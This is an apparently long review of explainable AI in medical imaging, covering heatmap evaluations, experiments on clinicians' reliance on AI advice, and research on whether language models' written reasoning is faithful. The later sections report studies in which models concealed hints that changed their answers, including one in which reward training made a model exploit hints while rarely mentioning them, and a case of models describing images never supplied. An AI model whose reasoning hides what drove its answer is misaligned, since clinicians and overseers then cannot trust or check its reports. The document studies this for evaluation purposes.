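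Another weakness is that software extracted the training hospital's labels from written reports, so some of the apparent false positives there were probably real findings missing from the labels. This could have made the heatmaps look less informative than they were. Label errors are a much less plausible explanation for the results at Stanford and in Hanoi, where panels of radiologists agreed on the labels.

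Confidence did better than the alternatives, but the alternatives were weak. Its scores for positive calls ranged from 0.607 to 0.685, so a wrong call ranked above a correct one in roughly a third of pairs or more. Even among the more confident half of the convolutional network's calls in Hanoi, 42.1% were false alarms. A hospital could reasonably use confidence to decide which answers to check first, but not which to leave unchecked.

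Heatmaps did slightly better at revealing missed findings. When the convolutional network wrongly reported that a finding was absent, its heatmap for that finding tended to be more concentrated on the chest than when the finding was truly absent. In these cases the network had often found almost enough evidence to pass the threshold, and most could already be detected from its confidence. With formulas refitted at each new site, enrichment raised the failure-detection score by 0.024 to 0.052 in three of the four combinations of model and new site. To use this, a hospital would need labelled local cases and a person or program to examine heatmaps for findings the model had not reported.

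Chapagai and colleagues recommend using such labelled cases to set the thresholds instead. At Stanford, the convolutional network still tended to give X-rays with fluid in the lungs higher scores than those without it. But its threshold, set at the training hospital, was too high for Stanford, and it reported the fluid in only one of 121 affected X-rays. A doctor who sees heatmaps only beside positive calls would have had no heatmap to inspect for the other 120. Testing the network on a few hundred labelled X-rays would have exposed the problem with the threshold and shown roughly where to set it.

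## Do people decide better when they see an explanation?

The three-site study left open whether a radiologist could get more information from a heatmap than a formula can extract. Experiments with people can test this, but they make up a small part of the research on explanations. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* (Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 371 studies and found that only 193 had validated their explanations. Of those, 104 relied on experts or users alone. An expert who says that a heatmap looks right has judged only whether it is plausible. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) reports that only about 5% of evaluations in explainable AI involve real users doing their own work.

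### What a fair test compares

Suppose an AI system reads 100 X-rays and gets 80 of them right. A doctor reads the same X-rays alone, then with the system's answers, and then with its answers and heatmaps. The figures in this table are invented.

| Who decides | Right on the 80 X-rays the AI gets right | Right on the 20 X-rays the AI gets wrong | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 58 | 12 | 70 |
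| AI alone | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Doctor with the AI's answer | 68 | 10 | 78 |
| Doctor with the answer and a heatmap | 76 | 6 | 82 |

The heatmaps raise the doctor's total from 78 to 82, but she catches only 6 of the AI's 20 errors with them, compared with 10 without. Her total rises because the heatmaps lead her to accept more of the AI's advice, most of which is right. A study that reported only the total would miss the drop in errors caught and make the heatmaps look like a success.

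All four rows are needed for the comparison. Without the third row, readers could credit the heatmaps with the whole improvement from 70 to 82, although the bare answers account for 8 of those 12 points. The second row is needed to see that the doctor with bare answers does worse than the AI alone.

Whether the heatmaps help overall depends on how often the AI is right. If p is the share of cases it gets right, g is the doctor's gain in accuracy on those cases and l is her loss on the others, then

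change in accuracy = p × g − (1 − p) × l

Here g is 0.10 (from 85% to 95%) and l is 0.20 (from 50% to 30%), so the heatmaps change the doctor's accuracy by 0.8 × 0.10 − 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.04, a gain of 4 percentage points. The change is zero when p, the share of cases the AI gets right, is l / (g + l), or two thirds. Below that, the heatmaps make the doctor less accurate. In Hanoi, only 43.4% of the convolutional network's positive calls were correct. On those calls, a doctor who responded to heatmaps in this way would be about 7 percentage points less accurate with them than without.

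In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that written explanations made 257 medical students 6.3 percentage points more accurate when the AI was right and 4.9 points less accurate when it was wrong. The AI was right 73% of the time, so average accuracy rose by about 3.3 points. Another version of the paper, *AI Transparency Paradox*, reports a gain of 4.3 points and a loss of 4.6, which would make the average gain smaller.

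The order of the conditions matters too. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), 116 clinicians diagnosed pictures of moles first without help, then with the AI's diagnoses, and then with explanations as well. Everybody saw the explanations last, so practice could account for part of any improvement. Researchers can avoid this by randomising the order or giving each condition to a different group.

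### Overreliance and underreliance

Overreliance is following wrong advice, and underreliance is rejecting correct advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) uses the term "appropriate reliance" to mean the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. Counting how often people agree with an AI doesn't measure this ability, because someone who accepts everything will appear to judge the advice well whenever the AI is accurate.

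Even the share of wrong advice that people accept can mislead, because a doctor who agrees with a wrong answer might have made the same mistake alone. Most researchers therefore ask for a decision before and after the advice, as 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed did. They can then calculate two rates:

- of the cases where the person starts out wrong and the AI is right, the share in which the person switches to the right answer;
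- of the cases where the person starts out right and the AI is wrong, the share in which the person keeps the right answer.

If a doctor at first misreads 20 X-rays that the AI reads correctly, and changes her mind on 12 after seeing its answer, she accepts good advice 60% of the time. If she correctly reads 10 that the AI gets wrong and keeps her answer on 7, she rejects bad advice 70% of the time. An explanation that raises the first rate and lowers the second has only made the AI more persuasive. To help her tell good advice from bad, it has to raise one rate without lowering the other.

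*Calibrating Reliance*, presented at a 2026 conference, tested over 300 medical professionals on six kinds of task, including knee scans and heart traces. Participants always made their own decision before seeing the AI's advice. The advice raised their accuracy by 2 percentage points, but appropriate reliance stayed well below 50%. Ignoring good advice was a bigger problem than following bad advice.

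Overreliance can still do great damage when it occurs. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that when an AI failed to mark a cancer, radiologists' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%, and they looked at the cancers less. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports 14 missed cancers and 14 false alarms among the test's 60 mammograms. The test deliberately included this many AI errors, so the overall effect in a clinic would be much smaller. A heatmap shown only beside positive findings would not have appeared for the missed cancers, so it could not have helped radiologists find them.

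Sun describes two kinds of intervention for reducing overreliance. Some make people consider the evidence for themselves, for instance by asking for their own answer first. Others, including explanations, try to help people better understand the system and how reliable it is. The results for both are mixed. Among the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, seven found that an intervention improved appropriate reliance, five found that it made reliance less appropriate, and six found no clear effect. Nearly all of the studies used novices, so they provide limited evidence about doctors.

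In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, a November 2026 experiment, written explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by 16%. But there was no evidence that their effect on whether people followed the advice depended on whether the advice was right, so the improvement doesn't show that people became better at judging the advice. The estimate was imprecise, and the experiment could have missed a modest difference.

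### Experiments from 2021 to 2024

The best-known experiments are a few years old and used weaker models than today's, but they remain useful because their designs separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the AI's advice.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues pointed out that explanations had improved joint performance in earlier studies only where the AI alone was better than both the person and the team. In that situation, a person can improve just by deferring to the AI. The researchers therefore chose tasks on which the AI was about as accurate as people: judging whether reviews were positive and answering law school admission questions. People with the AI's advice did better than either people or the AI alone, but adding explanations helped them no more than showing the AI's confidence alone. Explanations made people more likely to accept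 the advice whether or not it was right.

Jabbour and colleagues tested heatmaps on a much more serious task in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). They asked 457 clinicians to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was causing patients' breathing to fail. Some predictions came from deliberately biased models, such as one that reported pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over. These models' heatmaps revealed the bias by highlighting parts of the X-ray that had nothing to do with the disease.

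| Advice | Change from the clinicians' unaided accuracy of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model, predictions only | +2.9 points |
| Ordinary model, predictions and heatmaps | +4.4 points |
| Biased model, predictions only | −11.3 points |
| Biased model, predictions and heatmaps | −9.1 points |

If the argument from right reasons held in clinical practice, the heatmaps should have cancelled most of the harm from the biased model. They reduced it by about 2 points, which could easily be chance. They did not make the harm worse, so this experiment is evidence that the heatmaps failed as a warning, not that they increased overreliance. Ribeiro and colleagues' students did notice the snow behind the wolves, but they had taken courses in machine learning and were asked what the classifier was doing, while the clinicians were diagnosing patients.

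The kind of explanation can also matter. Prinster and colleagues, in *Care to Explain?* (2024), gave 220 physicians chest X-rays with AI advice. One group saw the important area marked on the X-ray, and the other saw a similar case for comparison. When the advice was right, the physicians with marked areas were right 92.8% of the time, compared with 85.3% for the other group. Marking the area seems to have made correct advice more convincing. More worryingly, when the advice was wrong, both groups were right only about a quarter of the time (23.6% with marked areas and 26.1% with similar cases). Kraft and colleagues add that the physicians were largely unaware of how the type of explanation influenced them.

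In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two, people or AI, did better alone. Explanations made no significant difference to the second comparison. The experiments covered very different tasks, so explanations may still help in some of them, but anyone who expects better decisions from adding one is assuming that their own case differs from the average.

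Explanations may reduce overreliance when they make an AI's answer much easier to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos and colleagues proposed that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit. In five studies with 731 participants, people solved mazes with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong, and the explanation highlighted its route. The highlighting made little difference in easy mazes, where the answer was easy to check anyway. In hard mazes, following the highlighted route took much less effort than solving the maze, and overreliance fell.

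A highlighted route through a maze is an unusual explanation because anyone can check the answer by looking at whether the route crosses a wall, without asking whether the explanation is faithful. A heatmap over a lung doesn't allow this, since the radiologist still has to decide whether the cloudy area under the colour is pneumonia. It might help them find the area faster, though, especially when the area is small.

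### A trial with brain scans

*Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial with one of the most favourable results for explanations in medicine. The trial has since appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health*. It tested how well people detect bleeding inside the skull, which is urgent but can be small and hard to see on a CT scan. The 125 participants were 50 radiologists and 75 other doctors and trainees. Each read 50 head scans three times, in separate sessions and random order: without AI, with the AI's prediction, and with the prediction and annotations on the scan. The AI was right in 80% of cases.

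The annotations reduced underreliance on the AI and improved accuracy and confidence, particularly on difficult scans that did show bleeding. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) gives an odds ratio of 1.84, with plausible values from 1.49 to 2.28. For a reader who is right 75% of the time alone, that would mean an accuracy of about 85%. But this ratio compares reading scans with correct, annotated AI advice to reading them without AI. It leaves out the cases where the AI was wrong, and it includes the benefit of being told the right answer, so it doesn't measure how much the annotations added.

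Gaube and colleagues concluded that rejecting good advice did more harm than accepting bad advice. The ratio of correct to wrong advice may partly explain this. With 40 correct answers and 10 wrong ones, a reader who rejects 15% of the correct advice makes 6 mistakes, while a reader who accepts 40% of the wrong advice makes 4. Rejecting good advice is likely to do more harm whenever the AI is right much more often than wrong, but the reverse could be true at a hospital where the AI performs badly. The conclusion still matters for hospitals with good systems, because a doctor who ignores an accurate program loses most of its benefit. An annotation that shows her the bleeding she overlooked is a good remedy.

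Such an annotation can be useful even if it isn't faithful to what the model based its answer on, because it marks where the bleeding is supposed to be and the doctor can look there and judge for herself. In that respect it is closer to the highlighted route through the maze than to a map of the model's attention. However, checking takes effort, and readers with correct annotated advice were on average 1.8 seconds faster than without AI, a difference that could be due to chance.

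### When heatmaps reduced overreliance

A small study of mammograms found that saliency maps helped radiologists resist wrong advice from an AI. In *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation* (Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues, 2026), six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms alone, then with AI, and then with AI and Grad-CAM saliency maps, with at least a month between readings. For 30% of the mammograms, the researchers secretly moved the AI's assessment one category up or down on a scale like the one radiologists use to rate suspicion of cancer.

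Half of the altered assessments appeared before the radiologist had made a decision, and half appeared afterwards. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, the radiologists followed the wrong advice this often:

| When the AI's assessment appeared | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Before the radiologist's decision | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
| After the radiologist's decision | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

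This is a large improvement on the right measure. The least experienced radiologists improved most, with their rate in the first row falling from 41.7% to 20.0%, although there were only two of them. After adjusting for other differences, the researchers estimated that heatmaps lowered the odds of following wrong advice by 44% when that advice came first. Without that adjustment, the reduction was 62%.

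There are two reasons to doubt that ordinary heatmaps would do as well. The radiologists always saw the heatmaps last, after they had read the same mammograms twice, and a month may not be long enough to forget all of them. The researchers also created the errors artificially, by altering the AI's assessment after the model had produced it, so the heatmap probably still reflected the original output. A radiologist might have noticed that a high suspicion score didn't fit a faint heatmap, or the reverse. When a model makes a real mistake, its heatmap comes from the same calculation and will usually fit the mistake, as with the false alarms in Hanoi.

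### Professionals and laypeople

Experience changes how people use explanations. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe) describes a study by Orson Xu and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. Laypeople judged whether moles were cancerous, while primary care doctors had the harder task of suggesting diagnoses for skin diseases. Some participants saw only the AI's prediction and confidence, and others also saw a heatmap, similar images or a written explanation.

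Every kind of explanation improved the laypeople's accuracy, but largely because they deferred to the AI. The AI's errors hurt their performance more than its correct answers helped, and they improved overall only because it was usually right. They deferred most when the explanations were written. The doctors mostly caught the AI's errors and did best when they saw only its prediction. Xu thinks a doctor already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, while a layperson uses the explanation to form an opinion. Consistent with this, people deferred more when they saw the explanation before making their own diagnosis.

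The doctors' ability to catch errors in the skin task is encouraging, but professionals reading chest X-rays and mammograms followed many wrong answers. The tasks differ in how much a doctor can see without help. Anyone who uses the skin result to argue that experts are safe from overreliance would need to show that their own experts can judge the cases unaided.

Professionals can also benefit from explanations when reviewing work they have already done. Kraft and colleagues asked eight professional sleep scorers to each mark arousals in about twelve hours of recordings. Arousals are brief disruptions of sleep that doctors count when diagnosing disorders such as sleep apnoea. The scorers worked alone, with an AI that gave only its answers, or with one that also gave explanations. Some used the AI from the start, while others scored the recording first and then used the AI to check their work.

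When scorers used the AI to check their work, explanations improved their median performance on individual events by about 30% compared with answers alone. Seven of the eight scorers said they would adopt the system with at most minor changes. But the explanations and the later check both took more time, and most scorers preferred to have help from the start.

The study had only eight participants, and its comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the saliency maps. The version with explanations also showed the model's confidence and its threshold for reporting an arousal, which may have been what helped. The evaluation favours the AI too. Kraft and colleagues scored the results against the same clinical standard they had used to train the model, and experts often disagree about arousals, so a participant who accepted the AI's view on a doubtful case would often have scored better. The study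 is still better evidence than most about everyday use, because it tested professionals on a task they do for a living.

### Can people predict a model from its heatmaps?

In all of these experiments, people might fail because the explanations are unfaithful or because they can't use faithful ones. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separated these possibilities in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* by controlling how correct each heatmap was. They recruited 200 university graduates through an online service and asked them to predict an AI's decisions from its heatmaps.

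Each participant saw a series of curves, which the AI sorted into Class A and Class B. Every curve was 200 points long and contained a stretch of 30 points that decided its class. A peak in that stretch meant Class A, and a valley meant Class B. The rest of the curve had peaks and valleys of similar size, which made the important stretch hard to find without help. The heatmap showed where the stretch was but not whether to look for a peak or a valley. Nobody could use expert knowledge to do the task. The AI was imaginary, so the researchers knew the true reason for every decision.

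The researchers divided the participants into four groups. One group saw heatmaps that lay entirely over the deciding stretch, apart from some noise added to make them look realistic. For the other three groups, the researchers shifted the highlighted area sideways until only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered that stretch. Participants practised on 20 curves, learning the AI's decision after each one, and then predicted its decisions on another 20 without feedback. At the end, they described the pattern they thought the AI was using.

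| Share of the heatmap in the right place | Average share of decisions predicted correctly | Participants who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would score 50%, so heatmaps that were 70% correct were almost useless, and making them worse hardly mattered. The difference between heatmaps that were 100% and 85% correct was inconclusive, since the true drop could be anywhere from zero to 14.8 points. Baer and colleagues suspect that people learn almost nothing below some threshold between 70% and 100%, but four groups are too few to locate it. No one knows where the heatmaps of real systems fall on this scale, because measuring that would require knowing the true reasons for a real model's answers.

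The result for perfect heatmaps may matter more. People in that group averaged 69.0%, but their scores fell into two clusters. Twenty-three of the 51 participants predicted at least 16 of the 20 decisions correctly, while many of the others did little better than guessing. More than half could not predict the AI well, even with a completely faithful explanation of a very simple rule and 20 practice examples. In the two groups with the least correct heatmaps, nobody scored above 75%.

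People could also predict the AI without understanding it. Of the 23 people who predicted well with perfect heatmaps, 12 named the right pattern, 9 named a wrong one and 2 named none. Some may have learned to respond to the shape under the colour but found it hard to describe in a few words. Across all groups, 23 people described only the heatmap, saying for example that the AI focused on the hot areas. They treated the heatmap as the pattern itself, though it only showed where to look for the pattern.

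The participants were poor judges of their own understanding. Among those shown heatmaps that were 55% correct, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% of those shown perfect heatmaps. Participants' ratings of their understanding were related to their actual scores only when the heatmaps were fully correct, and then mainly among those who predicted well. A developer who tests a heatmap by asking users whether it helped them understand could get encouraging answers from people who were guessing.

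The study had no group without heatmaps, so it can't show whether the worst heatmaps misled people or just didn't help. Radiologists also have knowledge that might make up for an imprecise heatmap. Most importantly for high-stakes use, the imaginary AI was never wrong, so participants had to understand its rule but never had to spot a bad one. Predicting a model's behaviour is probably easier than deciding when to overrule it, so the modest results give little reason for optimism about the harder task.

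### What people say they trust

Health workers often say that explanations would make them trust AI more. *Artificial intelligence adoption in French cardiovascular care* reports that 64% of cardiologists had high confidence in AI for treatment decisions, rising to 84% when the AI gave a rationale. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, 79% of clinicians agreed that understanding how AI produces its results increases trust, but only 47% agreed that AI is reliable and accurate. A rationale can thus raise confidence by 20 percentage points even if no one has shown that it makes the advice more accurate.

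These surveys asked about explanations directly, which may exaggerate how much explanations matter. Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez (2026), in *Towards HCXAI*, surveyed 41 health professionals, who ranked clinical validation and bias above explainability as factors in whether to trust a system, though they still wanted explanations. Perhaps people think of accuracy first when they have to rank their reasons, but respond to what is on the screen when they judge a single system.

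Explanations do not reliably raise trust. In the breast cancer experiment reported in *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (2024), adding more explanation had no statistically significant effect on clinicians' reported trust. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* cites a review by Rosenbacke and colleagues in which explanations could raise trust, lower it or leave it unchanged. Clear and clinically relevant explanations tended to raise it, and confusing ones could lower it. Judging a colleague's report this way is sensible, but a clear explanation is as easy to produce for a wrong answer as for a right one.

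People's opinions of an explanation are also a poor guide to how they use it. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, cite an experiment that found no correlation between how useful people called explanations and how much the explanations influenced them. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tracked people's eyes while they decided whether to accept an AI's changes to a hospital's shift plan. Participants welcomed the explanations and spent time looking at them, but the explanations did not significantly change how often they accepted the advice or how confident they felt.

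Eye tracking showed that people looked less at the shift plan they were supposed to be checking when there was an explanation, which is more troubling than the lack of an effect. The researchers compare this to experiments in which people respond to being given a reason, regardless of its content. If radiologists did the same, a heatmap would take their attention away from the X-ray underneath it.

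Professionals also seem to trust an explanation because it is plausible. In *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2023), doctors and students saw explanations of medical models, with a score for how faithful each one was. The students, who couldn't judge the medicine, tended to go by the score, while the doctors gave more weight to whether the explanation matched what they knew. Judging by plausibility doesn't protect against a heatmap that is plausible but unfaithful, and the doctors' medical knowledge gave them a reason to ignore a score that could have warned them about one.

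## Can a model's written reasons take the place of heatmaps?

Language models and vision-language models can give their reasons in words, which are easier to read than a heatmap and can describe what the model found as well as where. A heatmap over the lower left lung may look the same whether the model detected cloudy tissue or scanner grain, but a written reason can specify which. Written reasons may also be false, however. In tests, models have often left out what changed their answer, and clinicians who saw only written reasons were worse at rejecting wrong advice than clinicians who saw heatmaps.

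A model can even describe an image it was never given. *CheXthought* (2026) asked several models to interpret a chest X-ray step by step without giving them one, and every model reported signs of disease every time. Although the request implied there was an image, a radiologist would have asked for it.

Many researchers still take written reasoning at face value. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) sampled recent papers in which models reason in writing. Of the 42 papers on medical AI, 16 treated the reasoning as a way to make the model interpretable.

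### Reasons before and after the answer

Each token a language model writes depends on all the text before it. If the model writes reasoning before answering, that text becomes part of the input it uses to compute the answer. Researchers call this reasoning a chain of thought, or CoT. Developers train current reasoning models to write long chains of thought because this makes their answers more accurate.

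An explanation written after the answer cannot have influenced it. The model writes the explanation to fit the existing answer, and could probably write an equally fluent one for an answer someone else had inserted. A chain of thought comes before the answer and so can affect it, though the answer may have been determined before the model wrote the first word.

Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that many products hide the chain of thought from users and show a summary by a smaller model, or just a label such as "analysing". A summary can leave out parts of the chain of thought.

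### The hint test

The usual test of whether written reasons are faithful works like an occlusion test in reverse, adding something to the input instead of hiding it:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. If the model switches to C, check whether its written reasons mention the professor.

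The result is a rate:

faithfulness rate = (switches to the hinted answer where the reasons mention the hint) / (all switches to the hinted answer)

If a hint changes 40 answers and the reasons mention it in 10 of them, the rate is 25%.

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues' *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* established the approach of giving models hints and checking whether their written reasoning mentions them. The hints included answers attributed to an authority and examples in which the position of an option gave the answer away, according to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026). The hints changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning never mentioned them. The commentary *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains that if a hint changes the answer while the reasoning stays much the same, the answer cannot depend on the reasoning alone.

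Those models had no special training in reasoning, but in 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes Claude, tested two that did. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where the hint had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1's reasoning mentioned it in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length is not a sign of honesty. In another experiment, training made a model use such hints more often to earn reward, but its reasoning mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

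### Measurements on newer models

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, using 498 questions. The models mentioned the hint at rates from 39.7% to 89.9%, and larger models did not consistently mention it more often. Models mentioned a hint from a stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, but a false claim that they had given the same answer in an earlier conversation only 35.5% of the time.

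DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8% in Young's study and 39% in Anthropic's. Young's higher rates are not evidence of progress since Anthropic's study, because Young's hints were more explicit and the program that decided what counted as a mention probably used a looser standard. Classifying Young's data a second way raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. The rates can help compare models within a study, but they do not measure how often a model's reasons are faithful in general.

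Young also searched for keywords from the hints and found them in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and 0%. Final answers are shorter, which may explain some of the gap, but a doctor who reads only the final answer would usually not learn about the hint.

Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, used subtler cues on 15 open-weight models, including recent ones such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. They gave each model information about a person's preferences, such as political views, sometimes in the user's message and sometimes through a tool, such as an email search. They asked for advice on a related question, then checked whether the advice followed the preference and whether the chain of thought recorded a decision to tailor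 it.

All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the information came from a tool than when the same words were in the user's message. The share of cases in which the advice silently followed the preference was 3 to 21 percentage points higher when the information came from a tool. Telling the models to name their sources reduced this difference for seven models and increased it for four.

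A hospital system that looks up a patient's record also gets its information from a tool, and the record may contain an earlier doctor's opinion. If the model follows that opinion without saying so, its answer will look like an independent second opinion when it is a copy of the first. Gema and colleagues did not test diagnoses, so their percentages can't be assumed to hold in hospitals, but the risk is easy to check for.

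Cues in images seem even harder for a model to put into words. In *Beyond What They Say*, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) asked vision-language models about the colour of a polygon in images with marks suggesting a wrong answer. In some cases, they added a written hint suggesting the same wrong answer. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small and fairly old model, on 50 scenes it had answered correctly without any cue.

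| Cues | Chose the suggested wrong answer | Chose it without mentioning any cue |
|---|---|---|
| Marks on the image | 44 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Marks and a written hint | 49 of 50 | 6 of 50 |

With the written hint, the explanations disclosed much more, mostly about the hint, and the answers were slightly worse. Only 8 of the 49 explanations for wrong answers in the second row mentioned the marks. When the researchers asked the model to state its evidence and any cues first, it still chose the suggested wrong answer on 39 of 40 matched scenes, but it mentioned a cue all 39 times. Not every model is this easy to mislead. A newer one, Qwen3.5-9B, followed the marks alone in 8 of 48 scenes.

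A hospital's marking on an X-ray is a visual cue of this kind. *Position, Not Provenance* (2026) describes a related test on chest X-rays, in which researchers added a fake opinion from a radiologist or a leaked answer, or drew a box on the image. The written cues changed the model's explanations more than the visual ones did.

Some researchers think the hint test is too harsh. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) attributes part of the apparent unfaithfulness to incompleteness, where the reasoning omits something but doesn't necessarily misreport the rest. The distinction is reasonable, but a doctor still lacks the information she most needs if a model's reasoning accurately describes a cloudy lung and omits the hospital's marking that changed the answer.

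### Reasoning that a model needs

A stronger objection to the hint test is that it covers the cases where written reasoning is least likely to be informative. The hints in most of these tests are easy to use. A model can use "the answer is C" in a single pass through its layers, without writing anything about it. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested this objection with clues that take some work to use.

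The researchers collected maths problems that a model had failed ten times out of ten, then gave the model a clue to each answer. One clue was an email exchange in which two colleagues discussed a brainteaser, and the model had to solve it and add 4 to get the answer. If the model got the maths problem right, it had almost certainly used the clue.

METR found only three runs, out of 21,272 with clues that the models could not use without written reasoning, in which the chain of thought plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the clue. A second model read the reasoning without seeing the clue. It detected 99.3% of the cases where a model had used a clue, including easy ones, and raised a false alarm in 3.8% of the cases where a model had solved the problem honestly.

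METR's main standard was looser than the one in the hint test. A chain of thought passed if it showed the working, even if it gave a false source for the numbers. When METR required the model to say that it was using a clue, the results were unreliable even for complex clues. METR also used an unusual prompt to get the models to rely on the clues at all, which may have led them to disclose more of their reasoning. However, attempts to make the models hide their reasoning did not change the results much.

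*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) also supports the general point. Researchers put errors into a model's reasoning and found that whether the rest of the answer followed from those errors depended on how difficult the task was. By contrast, *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that models can keep writing long after they have settled on an answer.

METR's detection rate probably doesn't extend to subtler influences, because an opinion that leans slightly to one side doesn't stand out the way a calculation unrelated to the maths problem does. Gema and colleagues also had a second model read the transcripts and judge whether the advice had followed a preference. It scored between 0.71 and 0.73, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and reading the chain of thought added at most 0.02.

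How much a model's written reasons reveal about its reading of an X-ray depends on the question. CheXNet detects pneumonia without writing any reasoning, so a vision-language model may not need to write any either, and what it does write might not reflect how it reached its answer. Working out a diagnosis from a scan, several blood tests and a list of drugs is more like METR's hard clues, so the model is more likely to need written reasoning. But shortcuts tend to be easy. A model can use a marking in the corner of the film without any intermediate steps, so it has little need to write down the fault that a doctor would most like to read about.

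### Text against heatmaps

In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) compared written explanations with heatmaps. Their 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant judged 80 X-rays. An AI suggested one finding for each X-ray, and 70% of its suggestions were correct. Participants saw only the suggestion for 20 of the X-rays, the suggestion and a Grad-CAM heatmap for another 20, the suggestion and a written explanation for another 20, and all three for the last 20.

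The model first chose a finding and then wrote an explanation to justify it, in a style learned from radiologists' reports. Nobody tested whether these explanations were faithful. Instead, three radiologists rated how much of the information in each explanation was medically correct. An explanation can score well on this even when the diagnosis is wrong, for instance if it accurately describes a cloudy area but attributes it to the wrong disease.

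None of the four conditions was significantly better than the others when averaged over all cases. Differences appeared when the researchers separated correct advice from incorrect advice, and the better-rated half of the explanations from the worse-rated half.

| Advice | Explanation | Effect of written explanations alone |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | All | Accuracy 6.2 points lower than with heatmaps, and 7.3 points lower than with both |
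| Wrong | Better half | Clinicians 10.1 points more likely to agree with the AI than without an explanation |
| Right | Worse half | Accuracy 6.6 points higher than with heatmaps, and 5.7 points higher than with both |

In each row, the text made people more inclined to agree with the AI. This helped when the AI was right, even if the explanation was poor, and did harm when the AI was wrong.

With heatmaps, by contrast, clinicians seem to have treated a bad one as a warning, as expected from the argument from right reasons. But this helps only if bad heatmaps come with wrong answers. When a good heatmap accompanied wrong advice, or a bad one accompanied right advice, accuracy was 4.9 points lower than with no explanation.

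Text and heatmaps together did best when the quality of the explanation matched that of the advice. Accuracy was then 7.1 points higher than with text alone and 4.5 points higher than with heatmaps alone. This gives some reason to show text beside a heatmap, but less reason to replace the heatmap with text. It is unclear how often the quality of explanations and advice would match in a clinic, because the researchers chose cases to cover the whole range of explanation quality.

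A hospital that followed the participants' preferences would have made the wrong choice. On average, participants ranked text alone first and heatmaps last, below having no explanation. They also thought the AI with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the AI with text, though the same classifier made all the suggestions.

### Later studies with doctors

A larger trial from April 2026 compared kinds of text but had no heatmaps. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, each with a scan and a short description. One group worked alone. The others had help from GPT-4, a 2023 model, in one of three formats.

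| What the radiologists saw | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | How often they gave GPT-4's wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 25.0–30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses with short reasons | 65% (first choice) | 2.5 points | 63.3–80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

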